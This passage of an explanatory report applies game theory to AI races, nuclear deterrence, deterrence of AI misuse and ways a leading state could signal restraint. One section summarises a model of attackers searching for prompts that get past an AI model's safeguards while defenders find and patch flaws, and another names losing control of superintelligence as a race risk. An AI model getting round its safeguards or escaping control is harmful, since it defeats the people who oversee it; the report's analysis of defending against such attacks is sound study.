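The incentives to race and to attack both depend on how much the winner gains. Suppose that winning is worth 50 instead of 100, and that the rival loses 50 instead of 100 if the racer wins. Even if the racer were certain to succeed, stopping it would be worth only 50 to the rival, less than the 70 the rival expects to lose through retaliation, so the rival never attacks. Racing is then worth 20, which is no more than restraint is worth.

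Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that the gains from winning the race are smaller than many people fear, because nuclear weapons would still protect the loser. North Korea has a population 7 percent the size of the US population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make an invasion very unlikely. AGI would remove this protection only if it let a state destroy all of its opponent's nuclear weapons in a first strike or stop almost all of them in flight.

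A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at about the same time, using a plan nobody could test in advance. Suppose a state attacks 50 weapons and has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. There is still a 40 percent chance that at least one survives. With 200 weapons, the chance is 87 percent.

Fearon expects threatened states to respond with decoys, communications isolated from outside networks, and weapons that avoid missile defences, such as Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing. He therefore compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war can prevail over one with stronger conventional forces.

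Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion from conventional warfare. Even a perfect strategist has to gamble against an unpredictable enemy. Germany conquered France in 1940 with a plan that could have left its army encircled if the French and British had understood it sooner. Military innovations also lead to countermeasures, such as the jamming and protective nets used against drones in Ukraine. Victory on the battlefield does not guarantee political control, as the US found in Afghanistan and Iraq.

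Rendall and colleagues are less reassured. They suggest that people who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. A threat that is hard to imagine is not necessarily improbable. Fearon answers that if we allow AGI any power consistent with the laws of physics, only destroying all AI work everywhere would offer protection. That is a good reason to look for limits on what AGI could do, but it does not show that Fearon has found the right ones.

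Leaders also act on what they believe about the technology, so an exaggerated fear of falling behind can be as dangerous as a justified one. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to get it recommended a more aggressive US response that would bypass normal government procedures. This result supports the link between expected gains and aggression in Burdette and Demelash's framework, although the participants were not leaders facing a real crisis.

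Fearon thinks a planned nuclear first strike is unlikely even if AI makes one more likely to succeed. He is more worried about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. A few experts in the same collection disagree about whether a faster race would make such fears worse. Sarah Kreps thinks a faster and more open race could be safer, because she sees the most danger in a long period before AGI when states cannot tell how far their rivals have come. Miles Brundage expects speed to cause accidents and conflict, because competitors neglect safety and security.

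### War as one of three risks

Rendall and colleagues treat war as one of three dangers of a race, along with being overtaken by a rival and losing control of superintelligence. Suppose a state has a 50 percent chance of winning the race, there is a 90 percent chance of avoiding war, and the winner has an 80 percent chance of keeping control. If these are independent, the state has only a 36 percent chance of winning without a war or a loss of control.

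A race might also make war more likely by speeding up military automation, which leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis. A state that feared losing its nuclear deterrent might let AI decide when to launch. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system already automated part of that decision.

Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that states would start a preventive war over AI. Superintelligence is still theoretical, cyberattacks might not stop a project, and it is hard to imagine the US or China attacking a nuclear power over research that seems harmless. But the US risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a state might take that risk again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war between the US and China, and a race would add to the tension.

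Leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to go to war over it, but they are also less likely to take precautions against losing control of it.

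## When does misusing AI pay, and what deters it?

A criminal who uses AI to steal money makes much the same calculation as a state that sabotages a rival's project. In Becker's model of crime, the offender weighs the gain, *V*, against the chance, *q*, of a punishment of severity *R*. Becker added that enforcement costs money, so a society that wants to minimise its total losses will leave some offences unpunished.

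With AI misuse, defences may also stop an attack before it succeeds, and a response may take back the gain.

### Two thresholds

Suppose an attack succeeds unless a defence blocks it, which happens with probability *b*. The attacker pays the direct cost, *c*, either way, so it can expect (1 − *b*)*V* − *c*. The attack is not worth making if

*b* > 1 − *c*/*V*

*Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues, 2026) derives the same condition for attackers and defenders who both use AI. If *V* is 100 and the cost of an attack, *c*, is 10, defences have to stop more than 90 percent of attacks to deter them. If AI lowers *c* to 2, they have to stop more than 98 percent, so the share they can let through also falls to a fifth of what it was.

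Now suppose there is no defence, but others respond with probability *q*, take back the gain and impose a loss of *R*. Leaving out the direct cost, the attacker can expect (1 − *q*)*V* − *qR*, which is negative if

*q* > *V*/(*V* + *R*)

With *V* at 100 and *R* at 60, the response has to be more than 62.5 percent likely to deter the attacker. If *R* rises to 300, it has to be more than 25 percent likely. If the attacker could keep the gain, as in Becker's version, a penalty of 60 would not deter it at any probability, because the penalty is smaller than the gain.

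Lowering the direct cost of an attack, *c*, changes this threshold much less. With that cost included, the threshold is (*V* − *c*)/(*V* + *R*), which rises only from 56 to 61 percent when *c* falls from 10 to 2.

Blocking and punishment also work well together. If an attack costs 2, gains the attacker 100 when it succeeds, and is blocked 90 percent of the time, the attacker still expects a net gain of 8. Adding a 14 percent chance of a penalty of 60, whether or not the attack succeeds, is enough to deter it.

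### Four ways AI changes the calculation

AI can make attacks cheaper, make them more likely to succeed, make attackers harder to identify, or improve defences. If the attacker keeps any gain and risks punishment whether or not it succeeds, an attack is worth

*p*(1 − *b*)*V* − *qR* − *c*

where *p* is the chance of success if no defence blocks the attack. In the next table, *V* is 100 and *R* is 60. At first, *p* is 50 percent, *b* is 60 percent, *q* is 25 percent and *c* is 10.

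| Change | Value of the attack | Blocking rate needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| None | −5 | 50% |
| The cost falls from 10 to 2 | 3 | 66% |
| The chance of success rises from 50 to 80 percent | 7 | 69% |
| The chance of punishment falls from 25 to 10 percent | 4 | 68% |
| The blocking rate rises from 60 to 80 percent | −15 | 50% |
| All four | 8 | 90% |

Each change that favours the attacker is enough on its own to make the attack worthwhile. When all four changes happen together, the attack is worthwhile even though the defences let through half as many attacks as before.

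### When both sides search for the same flaw

The blocking rate depends partly on who finds a weakness first. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) studies attacks on AI systems, such as prompts that get past a model's safeguards. It first examines whether a defender could find and repair every flaw.

The defender eventually fixes every flaw if the number of possible attacks is finite, each flaw has some minimum chance of discovery in every round of testing, and repairs work and last. With 1,000 flaws and a 1 percent chance of finding each one per round, about 990 rounds are enough to be 95 percent sure that none is left. But developers keep giving models longer memories and new tools, which create new kinds of attack. The defender may eventually fix each flaw and still have some unfixed at any given time.

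Majumdar and Chavan therefore also ask what it takes to deter an attacker from searching. They use a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other responds. The defender decides how much to spend on testing and repair, and the attacker sees this and decides how hard to search.

The defender finds and fixes the flaw at a rate *m*. The attacker finds it at a rate *ra*, where *a* is its effort and *r* is how productive that effort is. The attacker's chance of being first is therefore *ra*/(*ra* + *m*). If it is first, it gains *v* per unit of time until the defender repairs the system, which takes 1/*μ* on average. With a cost of *k* for each unit of effort, the attacker can expect

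(*v*/*μ*) × *ra*/(*ra* + *m*) − *ka*

The first bit of effort raises the attacker's chance of being first by *r*/*m* per unit, and being first is worth *v*/*μ*. Further effort adds less and less. So if the first bit of effort is not worth its cost, the attacker does not search at all. This is the case when

*mμ* ≥ *vr*/*k*

The defender's discovery rate times its repair rate must be at least the attacker's benefit per unit of time, multiplied by the attacker's productivity and divided by the cost of the attacker's effort.

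Faster repair deters attackers by reducing what they can gain. An attacker that expects to lose access after a day has less reason to search than one that expects to keep it for a month. The next table uses the paper's illustrative values, *v* = 4 and *r* = *k* = 1, so the product of the two rates has to reach 4.

| Discovery rate (*m*) | Repair rate (*μ*) | Attacker's effort | Chance of a break-in | Expected time under attack |
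|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.83 | 29% | 0.29 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.41 | 29% | 0.15 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Doubling either the discovery rate or the repair rate lowers the chance of a break-in by the same amount, but faster repair also shortens any break-in. Better testing can make the attacker try harder, because the attacker has to search faster to be first. If the discovery rate rises from 0.5 to 1 while the repair rate stays at 1, the attacker's effort rises from 0.91 to 1.00, but the chance of a break-in still falls from 65 to 50 percent.

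If AI makes attackers four times as productive, a defender has to quadruple the product of its discovery rate and its repair rate to keep up. It could do this by using AI to double both rates.

### When deterrence costs too much

A defender may prefer to accept some attacks, as Becker's society does. Suppose a break-in costs the defender 8 per unit of time, raising the discovery rate by one unit costs 1.5, and raising the repair rate by one unit costs 2. Starting from the first row of the table, doing nothing would cost the defender 4 on average, and deterring the attacker would cost at least 3.4. The best choice is a smaller investment that leaves a one in three chance of a break-in and costs 3.0, including the expected damage.

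The defender counts only its own losses. If a break-in caused other people as much loss as it caused the defender, the total loss would be 16 per unit of time, and full deterrence would be best for everyone combined. A company may therefore spend too little on security for the same reason that it may release a risky model too early.

The model also assumes that the attacker's gain ends when the defender repairs the system. That fits an attacker who needs continued access, but not one who needs only a moment to steal a file or cause permanent damage. If the attacker gains a fixed amount *V* as soon as it breaks in, the condition becomes *m* ≥ *Vr*/*k*, and faster repair no longer deters the attacker.

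### Attackers who choose another target

An attacker who finds one target too well defended can look for an easier one. In Bashir and colleagues' model, the blocking threshold applies only to defended targets, and attacking an undefended one is worthwhile whenever *V* is greater than *c*.

The simulations suggest that defence can spread. Each participant can attack others, defend itself, do both or do neither, and tends to copy those who do better. When participants interact only with their four nearest neighbours, defenders form clusters, and defending without attacking dominates over a wider range of costs and benefits than when anyone can interact with anyone else. This may not apply to criminals, who have little to defend and so less reason to copy successful defenders.

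Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, ask when an attacker would strike an AI model that many financial firms share instead of a single firm. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views. The attacker chooses the shared model if

*λMK* − *C*₁ > *λD* − *C*₂

Here *K* is the number of firms that use the shared model, and *M* is the harm to each firm if the attacker strikes the model. An attack on a single firm does harm *D*. Attacking the shared model costs the attacker *C*₁, and attacking a single firm costs *C*₂, with expected punishment included in both. The weight *λ* is how much the attacker values each unit of harm.

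Suppose *M* is 1, *D* is 10 and attacking a single firm costs 5. Attacking the shared model costs 60, plus an expected punishment of 40. A thief with a *λ* of 1 attacks the shared model only if more than 105 firms use it. A group that wants to cause disruption might have a *λ* of 10 and ignore punishment, in which case it attacks the shared model if at least 16 firms use it.

If 120 firms use the model, both the thief and the disruptive group attack it. Suppose better security then raises the cost of attacking the model by 50. The thief's threshold rises to 155 firms, so it attacks a single firm instead, which is still worth 5 to it. The disruptive group's threshold rises only to 21 firms, so it still attacks the model.

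Security has reduced the harm the thief does from 120 to 10, even though the thief still steals. Diverting an attacker to another target can therefore be worthwhile if the new target matters less, but it achieves little if the new target is just as important and only less well protected.

The worst outcomes depend mostly on the disruptive group. If such a group successfully attacks the shared model in 2 percent of years, and nothing else does as much harm, those attacks account for all of the worst 2 percent of years, regardless of how many thieves choose other targets. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that past incidents, most of which were crimes committed for profit, are a poor guide to the worst case, and they recommend also testing the financial system against hypothetical attacks. Their conclusion holds only if a capable group with such aims exists, which past incidents cannot establish either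 way.

They also find that spending more on detection can push attackers towards attacks that cannot be reversed once detected. This result holds for an attacker whose total effort is fixed. An attacker who could reduce that effort might respond to better detection by giving up some attacks.

### Who decides whether to retaliate?

Punishment deters only if the attacker expects it, and several governments may have to agree on it. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* examines how a military coalition's voting rule affects deterrence. The same arithmetic would apply to governments deciding together whether to punish a state for misusing AI, though the paper does not discuss AI.

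Suppose a coalition has four members who vote independently and have equal votes. After a real attack, each has a 60 percent chance of voting to retaliate. After a false alarm, such as an accident or an attack by someone else, each has a 20 percent chance. The last column of the table applies the punishment threshold to an attacker who would gain 100.

| Votes needed | Chance of retaliation after an attack | Chance of retaliation after a false alarm | Punishment needed to deter |
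|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 59% | 3 |
| 2 | 82% | 18% | 22 |
| 3 | 48% | 3% | 110 |
| 4 | 13% | 0.2% | 672 |

If retaliation requires a unanimous vote, the coalition almost never punishes the innocent, but retaliation is so unlikely that only an enormous penalty deters misuse. If a single vote is enough, even a small penalty deters misuse, but the coalition retaliates after most false alarms.

The paper compares seven ways of weighting the votes in 14 settings, each with different chances of correct and mistaken votes. On average, equal votes separate real attacks from false alarms best, and giving one member all the power does worst. With equal votes, the best threshold for retaliating is usually two votes out of four. (The paper calls this majority rule, although two votes are only half.) The coalition then retaliates after an average of 92 percent of attacks and 12 percent of false alarms,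 excluding one setting in which the members do little better than guessing.

That recommendation assumes that a missed retaliation and a mistaken one are equally bad. In the coalition above, if real attacks and false alarms are equally common, requiring three votes is better than requiring two when a mistaken retaliation is more than 2.25 times as bad as a missed one. Governments could reasonably think it is much worse than that, because a mistaken retaliation might start a war.

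In the model, if AI makes attackers harder to identify, deterrence requires a larger penalty and the coalition retaliates after more false alarms. Suppose each member initially has an 85 percent chance of voting to retaliate after an attack and a 5 percent chance after a false alarm. With two votes needed, a penalty of just over 1 is enough to deter a gain of 100, and the coalition retaliates after 1.4 percent of false alarms. If AI changes those chances to 60 and 20 percent, the penalty needed rises to about 22, and the coalition retaliates after 18 percent of false alarms.

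Real governments share intelligence and influence each other, so their errors are not independent. If all four relied on the same mistaken report, requiring more votes would offer little protection.

### How much does AI help attackers?

These calculations need estimates of *p* and *c*. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides the evidence on AI misuse into three stages: plausibility, performance and observed use.

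In a plausibility test, experts usually try to make a system help with a particular misuse to find out whether it can do so at all. Success shows that the risk is worth studying further, but failure does not show that the system is safe, because a better prompt or an added tool might bring out the ability later.

Performance tests measure how well and how reliably the system works, and at what cost. They are the most direct source of estimates for *p* and *c*, but only if researchers compare the system with what people could already use. In a 2023 exercise, students at MIT obtained information about dangerous pathogens from chatbots. Goldstein and Sastry point out that the exercise did not test whether the chatbots were more useful than a search engine, so it could not show how much AI added.

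Observed use shows what people actually do with AI, which also depends on what they want and fear. Predictions about how people will use a technology can be wrong. In the 1980s, US government analysts worried that publishing encryption source code would let the Soviet Union break into American networks. Instead, criminals used encryption to hide from the police. But observed use leaves out any misuse that companies and investigators fail to detect, and successful attackers may be the best at hiding.

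*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a preregistered trial in which 153 people with little experience attempted biological laboratory work that has both peaceful and harmful uses. The trial ran from June to August 2025. Participants were randomly assigned to use either large language models or only the internet, and independent judges assessed the results. Of those with language models, 5.2 percent completed the work, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet.

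The trial therefore found no sign that AI helped novices finish the work. But if the two groups were about the same size, only about four people finished in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, a standard 95 percent confidence interval ranges from AI cutting the completion rate by more than three quarters to nearly tripling it.

A difference within that range can change the decision to attack. If *V* is 100 and *c* is 10, an action is not worth taking with a 6.6 percent chance of success, but it is with a 19 percent chance. These percentages are not estimates of *p* for a real attack, because finishing laboratory tasks is only part of what an attack would require.

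The participants used models from mid-2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones. The result is good evidence that those earlier models did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence about what novices could do with current models. It also does not show how much AI helps trained scientists.

### Attackers who are hard to deter

Some people want to cause harm for its own sake and would give up almost anything to do so. If *V* is 10,000 and *c* is 10, defences have to stop more than 99.9 percent of attacks to deter them. Even a penalty of 900 that also cancels the gain has to be 92 percent likely to deter them. An attacker who expects to die, or who welcomes punishment for the publicity, has an *R* of zero or less, so no probability of punishment is high enough to deter them.

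Other attackers misjudge their chances. Suppose an attack has a 5 percent chance of success, *V* is 100 and *c* is 10. The attack's expected payoff is −5, but someone who thinks the chance is 30 percent expects to gain 20 and goes ahead. If 1,000 people make this mistake, about 50 succeed. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, the attacker sees exactly how much the defender has invested, so it cannot make this mistake.

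Defences are still useful against people they do not deter. Blocking half of those 1,000 attacks would reduce successes from 50 to 25, whatever the attackers believed or wanted. For irreversible harm, Nagaraj and Lee favour removing an AI system's ability to take the dangerous action. That works against attackers who do not fear punishment, but legitimate users also lose the ability, and attackers who can get it from another system are not stopped.

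## How can a model handle goals whose value to the actor cannot be observed?

An attacker that ignores a threat may want its goal badly, overestimate its chance of success, or doubt that anyone will respond. An observer cannot tell these apart from the choice alone, and can infer only that the actor thinks *pV* is greater than its expected cost. That cost here includes the direct cost, the expected response and the value of restraint.

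Suppose the actor's expected cost is 30, of which 20 comes from the response. If it thinks its chance of success is 0.5, it must value the goal at 60 or more for acting to be worthwhile. If it thinks the chance is 0.2, that minimum rises to 150. If it also expects no response, its expected cost falls to 10 and the minimum to 50.

All three actors in the next table go ahead, for different reasons.

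| Actor | Valuation | Chance of success it believes in | Expected cost it believes in | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong desire | 160 | 20% | 30 | 2 |
| Optimism | 70 | 50% | 30 | 5 |
| Disbelief in a response | 60 | 20% | 10 | 2 |

A government that cannot tell these three actors apart may choose the wrong policy. Evidence that the chance of success is 20 percent would stop only the optimist, and proof that the threat is real would stop only the actor that doubts it. The doubter would ignore a penalty that added 10 to the expected cost, though it would stop the other two.

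Observing more of an actor's choices only partly reveals how much it values a goal. If it goes ahead at an expected cost of 30 but holds back at 40, then *pV* lies between 30 and 40. Its valuation could be 60 to 80 if it thinks its chance of success is one half, or 150 to 200 if it thinks the chance is one fifth. To separate *p* from *V*, an observer needs a choice in which the chance of success is known. For example, if the actor refused to buy the same goal outright for 90, it values the goal at less than 90, so it must think its chance of success in the original choice is above a third.

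### Types with probabilities

In the 1960s, the economist John Harsanyi showed how to analyse games in which players do not know each other's payoffs. His method gives each player a set of possible types, each with its own payoffs and probability. A modeller can then predict how likely an action is without knowing how much the actor values the goal.

If every valuation from 0 to 200 is equally likely, an actor with a break-even valuation of 60 goes ahead with probability 70 percent, and one with a break-even valuation of 150 does so with probability 25 percent. These break-even valuations correspond to actors who believe their chance of success is 50 percent and 20 percent. If an observer thinks the actor is equally likely to hold either belief, the probability of action is the average, 47.5 percent.

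The observer can also learn from the actor's choice. If the actor goes ahead, the probability that it is an optimist rises from 50 to 74 percent, and the observer's average estimate of its valuation rises from 100 to 142. Going ahead is evidence of both optimism and a high valuation, and the observer's earlier beliefs determine how strongly it supports each.

Those earlier beliefs, called a prior, matter most for extreme actors. The next table compares two priors, each with an average valuation of 100. The exponential prior has no maximum valuation, but higher valuations are steadily less likely.

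| Break-even valuation | Chance of action, uniform from 0 to 200 | Chance of action, exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 70% | 55% |
| 150 | 25% | 22% |
| 250 | 0% | 8% |

Data on ordinary actors would hardly distinguish the two priors, but at a break-even valuation of 250, the probability of an attack is zero under one and 8 percent under the other. For a rare and catastrophic attack, how much to spend on prevention could depend on which prior is used.

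Many models avoid the problem by allowing only two types of actor, as Fudenberg and Koh do with a rational firm and one that never stops. This makes the mathematics easier but leaves out actors in between. Harsanyi's method also usually assumes a common prior, meaning that all players start from the same probabilities and know that they do. Two governments with different intelligence services and theories of AI may start from different probabilities.

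### Simulating the opponent's decision

Adversarial risk analysis does not assume a common prior. It models the decision from the point of view of one side, which assigns probabilities to the opponent's possible values and beliefs. A computer draws a set of values and beliefs from these probabilities, works out what an opponent who held them would do, and repeats this many times. The share of runs in which the opponent attacks is the estimated probability of an attack.

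Suppose, in the example, that the actor's valuation lies between 0 and 200, its estimated chance of success between 0.2 and 0.5, and its expected cost between 10 and 50, with all values in each range equally likely. The actor then goes ahead in about 54 percent of runs. A new penalty that raises the expected cost by 20 in every run lowers that share to about 28 percent. The analyst can therefore estimate the penalty's effect without knowing which kind of actor they are dealing with.

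*An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues, 2019) applies the method in detail to a Spanish document-management company whose competitor might flood its website with traffic to win its customers. The competitor can make up to 30 attempts. Each costs about €800 and has an estimated 0.2 percent chance of being detected. Detection would cost the competitor about €2.4 million.

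The competitor's decision was simulated 1,000 times for each level of protection. If the company had no protection, the competitor attacked in every run, usually making 25 or more attempts. With a weaker system costing €4,800, it still attacked in every run, but often made fewer attempts. It never attacked if the company had the strongest protection, which costs €12,000 a year.

That last result shows that a model's prediction can depend heavily on a guess about the opponent's preferences. With the paper's average figures, only about 3 percent of attempts get past the weaker system, so an attempt brings in about €1,200 and costs about €5,700, including the risk of detection. A competitor indifferent to risk would not attack. Rios Insua and colleagues assumed that the competitor likes risk, which may explain why it attacks.

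They had good data on some dangers. To estimate the risk of fire, for example, they used five years of records from the city of Vitoria, with 147 fires among about 1,300 industrial buildings. They had to rely largely on judgement for the competitor's motives, and they recommend checking whether small changes in such inputs alter the best defence. A simulated probability of 54 percent is only as good as the ranges used to produce it, even though it looks like a measured frequency. If all the experts overlook the same kind of attacker, running more simulations will not reveal the omission.

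An opponent that moves second is also simpler to simulate. In this case, the competitor sees the company's defences before deciding. If both sides had to choose at once, each would have to guess what the other expected it to do.

### How large would the valuation have to be?

A simpler approach is to calculate the break-even valuation and ask whether any real actor could plausibly value the goal more than that. The next table gives this valuation for several beliefs.

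| Chance of success the actor believes in | Expected cost of 10 | Expected cost of 30 | Expected cost of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 60 | 120 |
| 20% | 50 | 150 | 300 |
| 5% | 200 | 600 | 1,200 |

If valuations above 200 are implausible, an actor that gives itself a 5 percent chance of success will not go ahead at an expected cost of 30, whatever its exact valuation. At a break-even valuation of 20, nearly every interested actor will go ahead. The decision depends on the actor's exact valuation only in the middle of the table.

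Break-even analysis works best when something limits the prize. A thief cannot gain more money than the target has, but a group with a political aim has no such limit. Changing one input at a time can also make the range of break-even valuations look too narrow. With a believed chance of 35 percent and an expected cost of 30, the break-even valuation is 86. Varying only the chance from 20 to 50 percent gives a range of 60 to 150, and varying only the cost from 10 to 50 gives 29 to 143. Varying both gives 20 to 250.

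Sensitivity analysis applies the same idea to a whole model. In *Game-Theoretic Malware Detection*, MacQueen, Bombardieri and colleagues (2020) ask which antivirus tools an organisation should run if it cannot afford all of them. They estimate an attacker's reward from the damage each software flaw allows, and the effort required from how hard the flaw is to exploit. No data show how attackers weigh damage against effort, so the researchers try many weights. Across a wide range of weights, choosing tools at random in calculated proportions works better than always running the set with the best record.

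This is reassuring because the organisation can act on the advice without knowing what attackers want. But the result covers only the uncertainty that MacQueen and colleagues varied. They assume that all attackers have the same payoffs, and that an attacker gains more when the victim suffers more. A spy who wants to stay unnoticed might prefer a flaw that does little visible damage.

### Rules that work for any valuation

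A government can also look for a rule that gives an acceptable result whatever the actor wants. In the example, it could deter every actor with a valuation of up to 200 and a believed chance of up to 50 percent by raising the expected cost to 100. That is nearly three times the 35 needed to deter an average actor, and it may not deter someone whose valuation is above 200. A limit that physically or legally removes the option works at any valuation if the government can enforce it.

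*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) studies a regulator that does not know how a firm values a new technology or what the firm will privately learn about the technology's dangers. The paper proves that a fixed fee combined with a hard limit on development gives the regulator the best worst-case guarantee.

For example, suppose a limited release of an AI system is worth 20 to society if the system is safe and −10 if it is not, while a full release is worth 40 or −80. If the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, the expected value to society is 5 for the limited release and −20 for the full release. A firm that gets the same benefits but counts only a quarter of the harm expects 8.75 from the limited release and 10 from the full release, so it chooses the full release.

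A cap at the limited release guarantees society at least 5, whatever the firm learns from its tests. If the tests go so badly that the firm stops, society would want it to stop too, because the firm counts only part of the harm. If the tests go well, the firm stays at the cap. The same cap works whether the firm counts a quarter of the harm or a tenth, so the regulator doesn't have to know which.

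A tax gives weaker protection. A tax of 5 on the full release would stop the firm while it thinks the system is 50 percent likely to be safe. If its tests raised that to 70 percent, it would pay the tax, and society would get 9, including the tax, instead of 11 from the limited release. Koh and Sanguanmoo call it weak optimism when the firm is confident enough to continue but society, with the same information, would prefer to stop. This is especially likely when harms are rare and extreme, because every month without a disaster makes the firm more confident.

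The cap that provides this guarantee leaves society 20 worse off if the firm discovers that the system is certainly safe. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) therefore lets the cap change as the regulator learns from the technology's use or from the passage of time. The regulator would allow the full release if its own evidence raised the chance of safety to 80 percent and it expected to learn nothing more. The paper shows that, among the rules with the best guarantee, this adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace later.

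Both papers restrict what the firm can want. It may care more about the benefits than society does, or less about the harms, but it cannot gain from the harm itself, which excludes terrorists. Both also model only one firm, so the guarantee does not cover a company that releases an unsafe system to get ahead of a rival. And the regulator has to know what society wants, so society's valuations still have to be measured.

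### Why costly acts tell more than statements

Actors often gain by lying about how much they value a goal, so asking them is unreliable. A state has reason to exaggerate its resolve when it wants a concession, as Fearon noted, and to play down its ambitions when it fears an attack.

Suppose a rival will give up a disputed goal if it believes the other state values that goal at 150 or more. A state that values the goal at 160 will say so, but a state that values it at 60 will also say 160, so the rival learns nothing from the statement. If the state must first mobilise its army, and would lose 100 by doing so, only a state that values the goal at 160 will mobilise. A state that values it at 60 would end up 40 worse off even if the rival gave way. Mobilising is therefore good evidence that a state values the goal highly.

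It is harder to prove that one is harmless. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the US could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy their sovereignty, even if it gained a lead that made this easy. If it could, those rivals would have less reason for a preventive attack. Patell and Guest adapt Fearon's model of signals and distinguish four kinds, according to when the sender pays:

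| Signal | When the sender pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, only if it breaks its promise | A public promise that would damage its reputation if broken |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Spending money on a mobilisation |
| Instalments | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a foreign base |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | Assets that a third party holds |

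The model has two types of leading state. Suppose an aggressive state would gain 100 by exploiting its lead and a restrained state would gain nothing. The rival would lose 100 if the leading state exploited its lead, and each side would lose 30 in a preventive war.

In this model, sunk costs and instalments cannot distinguish a restrained state from an aggressive one. A restrained state would accept a loss of up to 30 to avoid the war. An aggressive state would accept a loss of up to 130, because it would also keep its chance to exploit the lead. It would therefore match any loss that the restrained state would accept. Costly signals of resolve work because the more resolved actor gains more from being believed, but here the aggressive state gains more from being believed to be restrained.

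Tied hands and reducible costs can work, because they change what the state will want to do later. If breaking the promise costs more than 100, even an aggressive state keeps it. The rival doesn't learn which type it faces but no longer needs to know. (The types do reveal themselves in one special case, where an aggressive state would rather fight now than leave its lead unused.)

The penalty for exploiting a lead has to exceed the leader's gain, which the rival cannot observe. Suppose the rival knows that the leader is aggressive but thinks its gain is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 200. The penalty then has to be at least 140 to reduce the chance of exploitation to 30 percent, the point at which a preventive war is no longer worthwhile. If the rival instead thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the leader is restrained, a penalty of 80 is enough. If it also thinks there is only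 a 50 percent chance that AI will ever provide such a lead, it does not attack even without a penalty. Patell and Guest make the same point in general terms and think that real rivals have such doubts.

### Which measures would convince a rival?

Patell and Guest propose some measures that the US could start now and others that depend on future technology. Most of the judgements in the last column follow from the weaknesses they describe.

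| Measure | How it would work | How far it would convince a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | Officials keep promising to respect other states' sovereignty | Little, because promises are cheap |
| Model specifications | Developers write respect for sovereignty into the documents that define how their AI should behave | Little, because they could rewrite the documents or retrain the AI |
| Appointments | People with a record of restraint run the armed forces and secret weapons programmes | Little, because leaders change |
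| Oversight of secret programmes | Congress receives fuller reports on weapons developed with AI | Somewhat, though the new rules could suggest that such weapons are close |
| War powers | The president has to consult Congress before a first strike | Somewhat, if the law covers fast and covert attacks |
| Limits built into chips | Hardware prevents AI from gaining certain dangerous capabilities | Potentially a lot, but the technology may take years |
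| Escrow | A third party holds valuable assets and keeps them if the US breaks its promise | A lot, if the assets are worth enough and the US cannot seize them |
| Active shields | Weapons fire only in response to an attack | A lot, if they make up most of the arsenal and rivals can check them |
| Automatic degradation | A US first strike disables important American systems | A lot, if the US cannot switch the mechanism off |

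The measures the US could adopt soonest are mostly the least convincing. For example, a public promise works only if someone will punish the state for breaking it. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might be too weak to punish the US.

Changes to the law could also fail to cover the attacks that rivals fear most. A 2014 bill on war powers defined a significant conflict as combat that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week. An attack by AI systems might fall outside that definition because it could involve no soldiers and end within hours.

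Escrow creates a material loss that does not depend on anyone's anger. But if the US gets its assets back on a fixed date, it can wait until then to attack. Patell and Guest therefore suggest placing AI chips permanently in another country, where American companies could use them remotely and the host could destroy them if the US broke its promise. The right amount to put in escrow is hard to set, because a sum that is enormous today might be trivial to a country whose economy AI has transformed.

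Active shields would have to detect attacks correctly, even though their owner might try to trick them into firing first and an enemy might try to keep them from firing at all. A simpler restriction, such as a missile that disables itself over a certain country, only requires the missile to detect its location. With automatic degradation, a false alarm could cripple the US even though it had done nothing wrong.

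A rival would also have to check that the US had no secret AI systems without these restrictions, and that the restricted systems were not helping to build unrestricted successors. A promise from the US government alone might not reassure Beijing, because Chinese military researchers have treated the achievements of Google DeepMind, a private company, as part of American state power.

Patell and Guest hope that several weak measures will be convincing together. This is more likely if they can't all fail at once. The same president could replace officials, abandon diplomatic promises and press companies to change their model specifications, so a rival should not count these as three separate safeguards. Chips in another country would add more assurance because a different government controls them.

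A signal that convinces a rival of the leader's good intentions may not prevent an attack, because those intentions could later change. In the example, a rival that is sure of the leader's intentions today will still attack if it sees more than a 30 percent chance that the leader will turn aggressive and exploit its lead. If that chance is 5 percent a year, the cumulative chance passes 30 percent in seven years. A rival that expects to catch up within five years can wait instead of attacking.

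### Survival, ideology and the future of humanity

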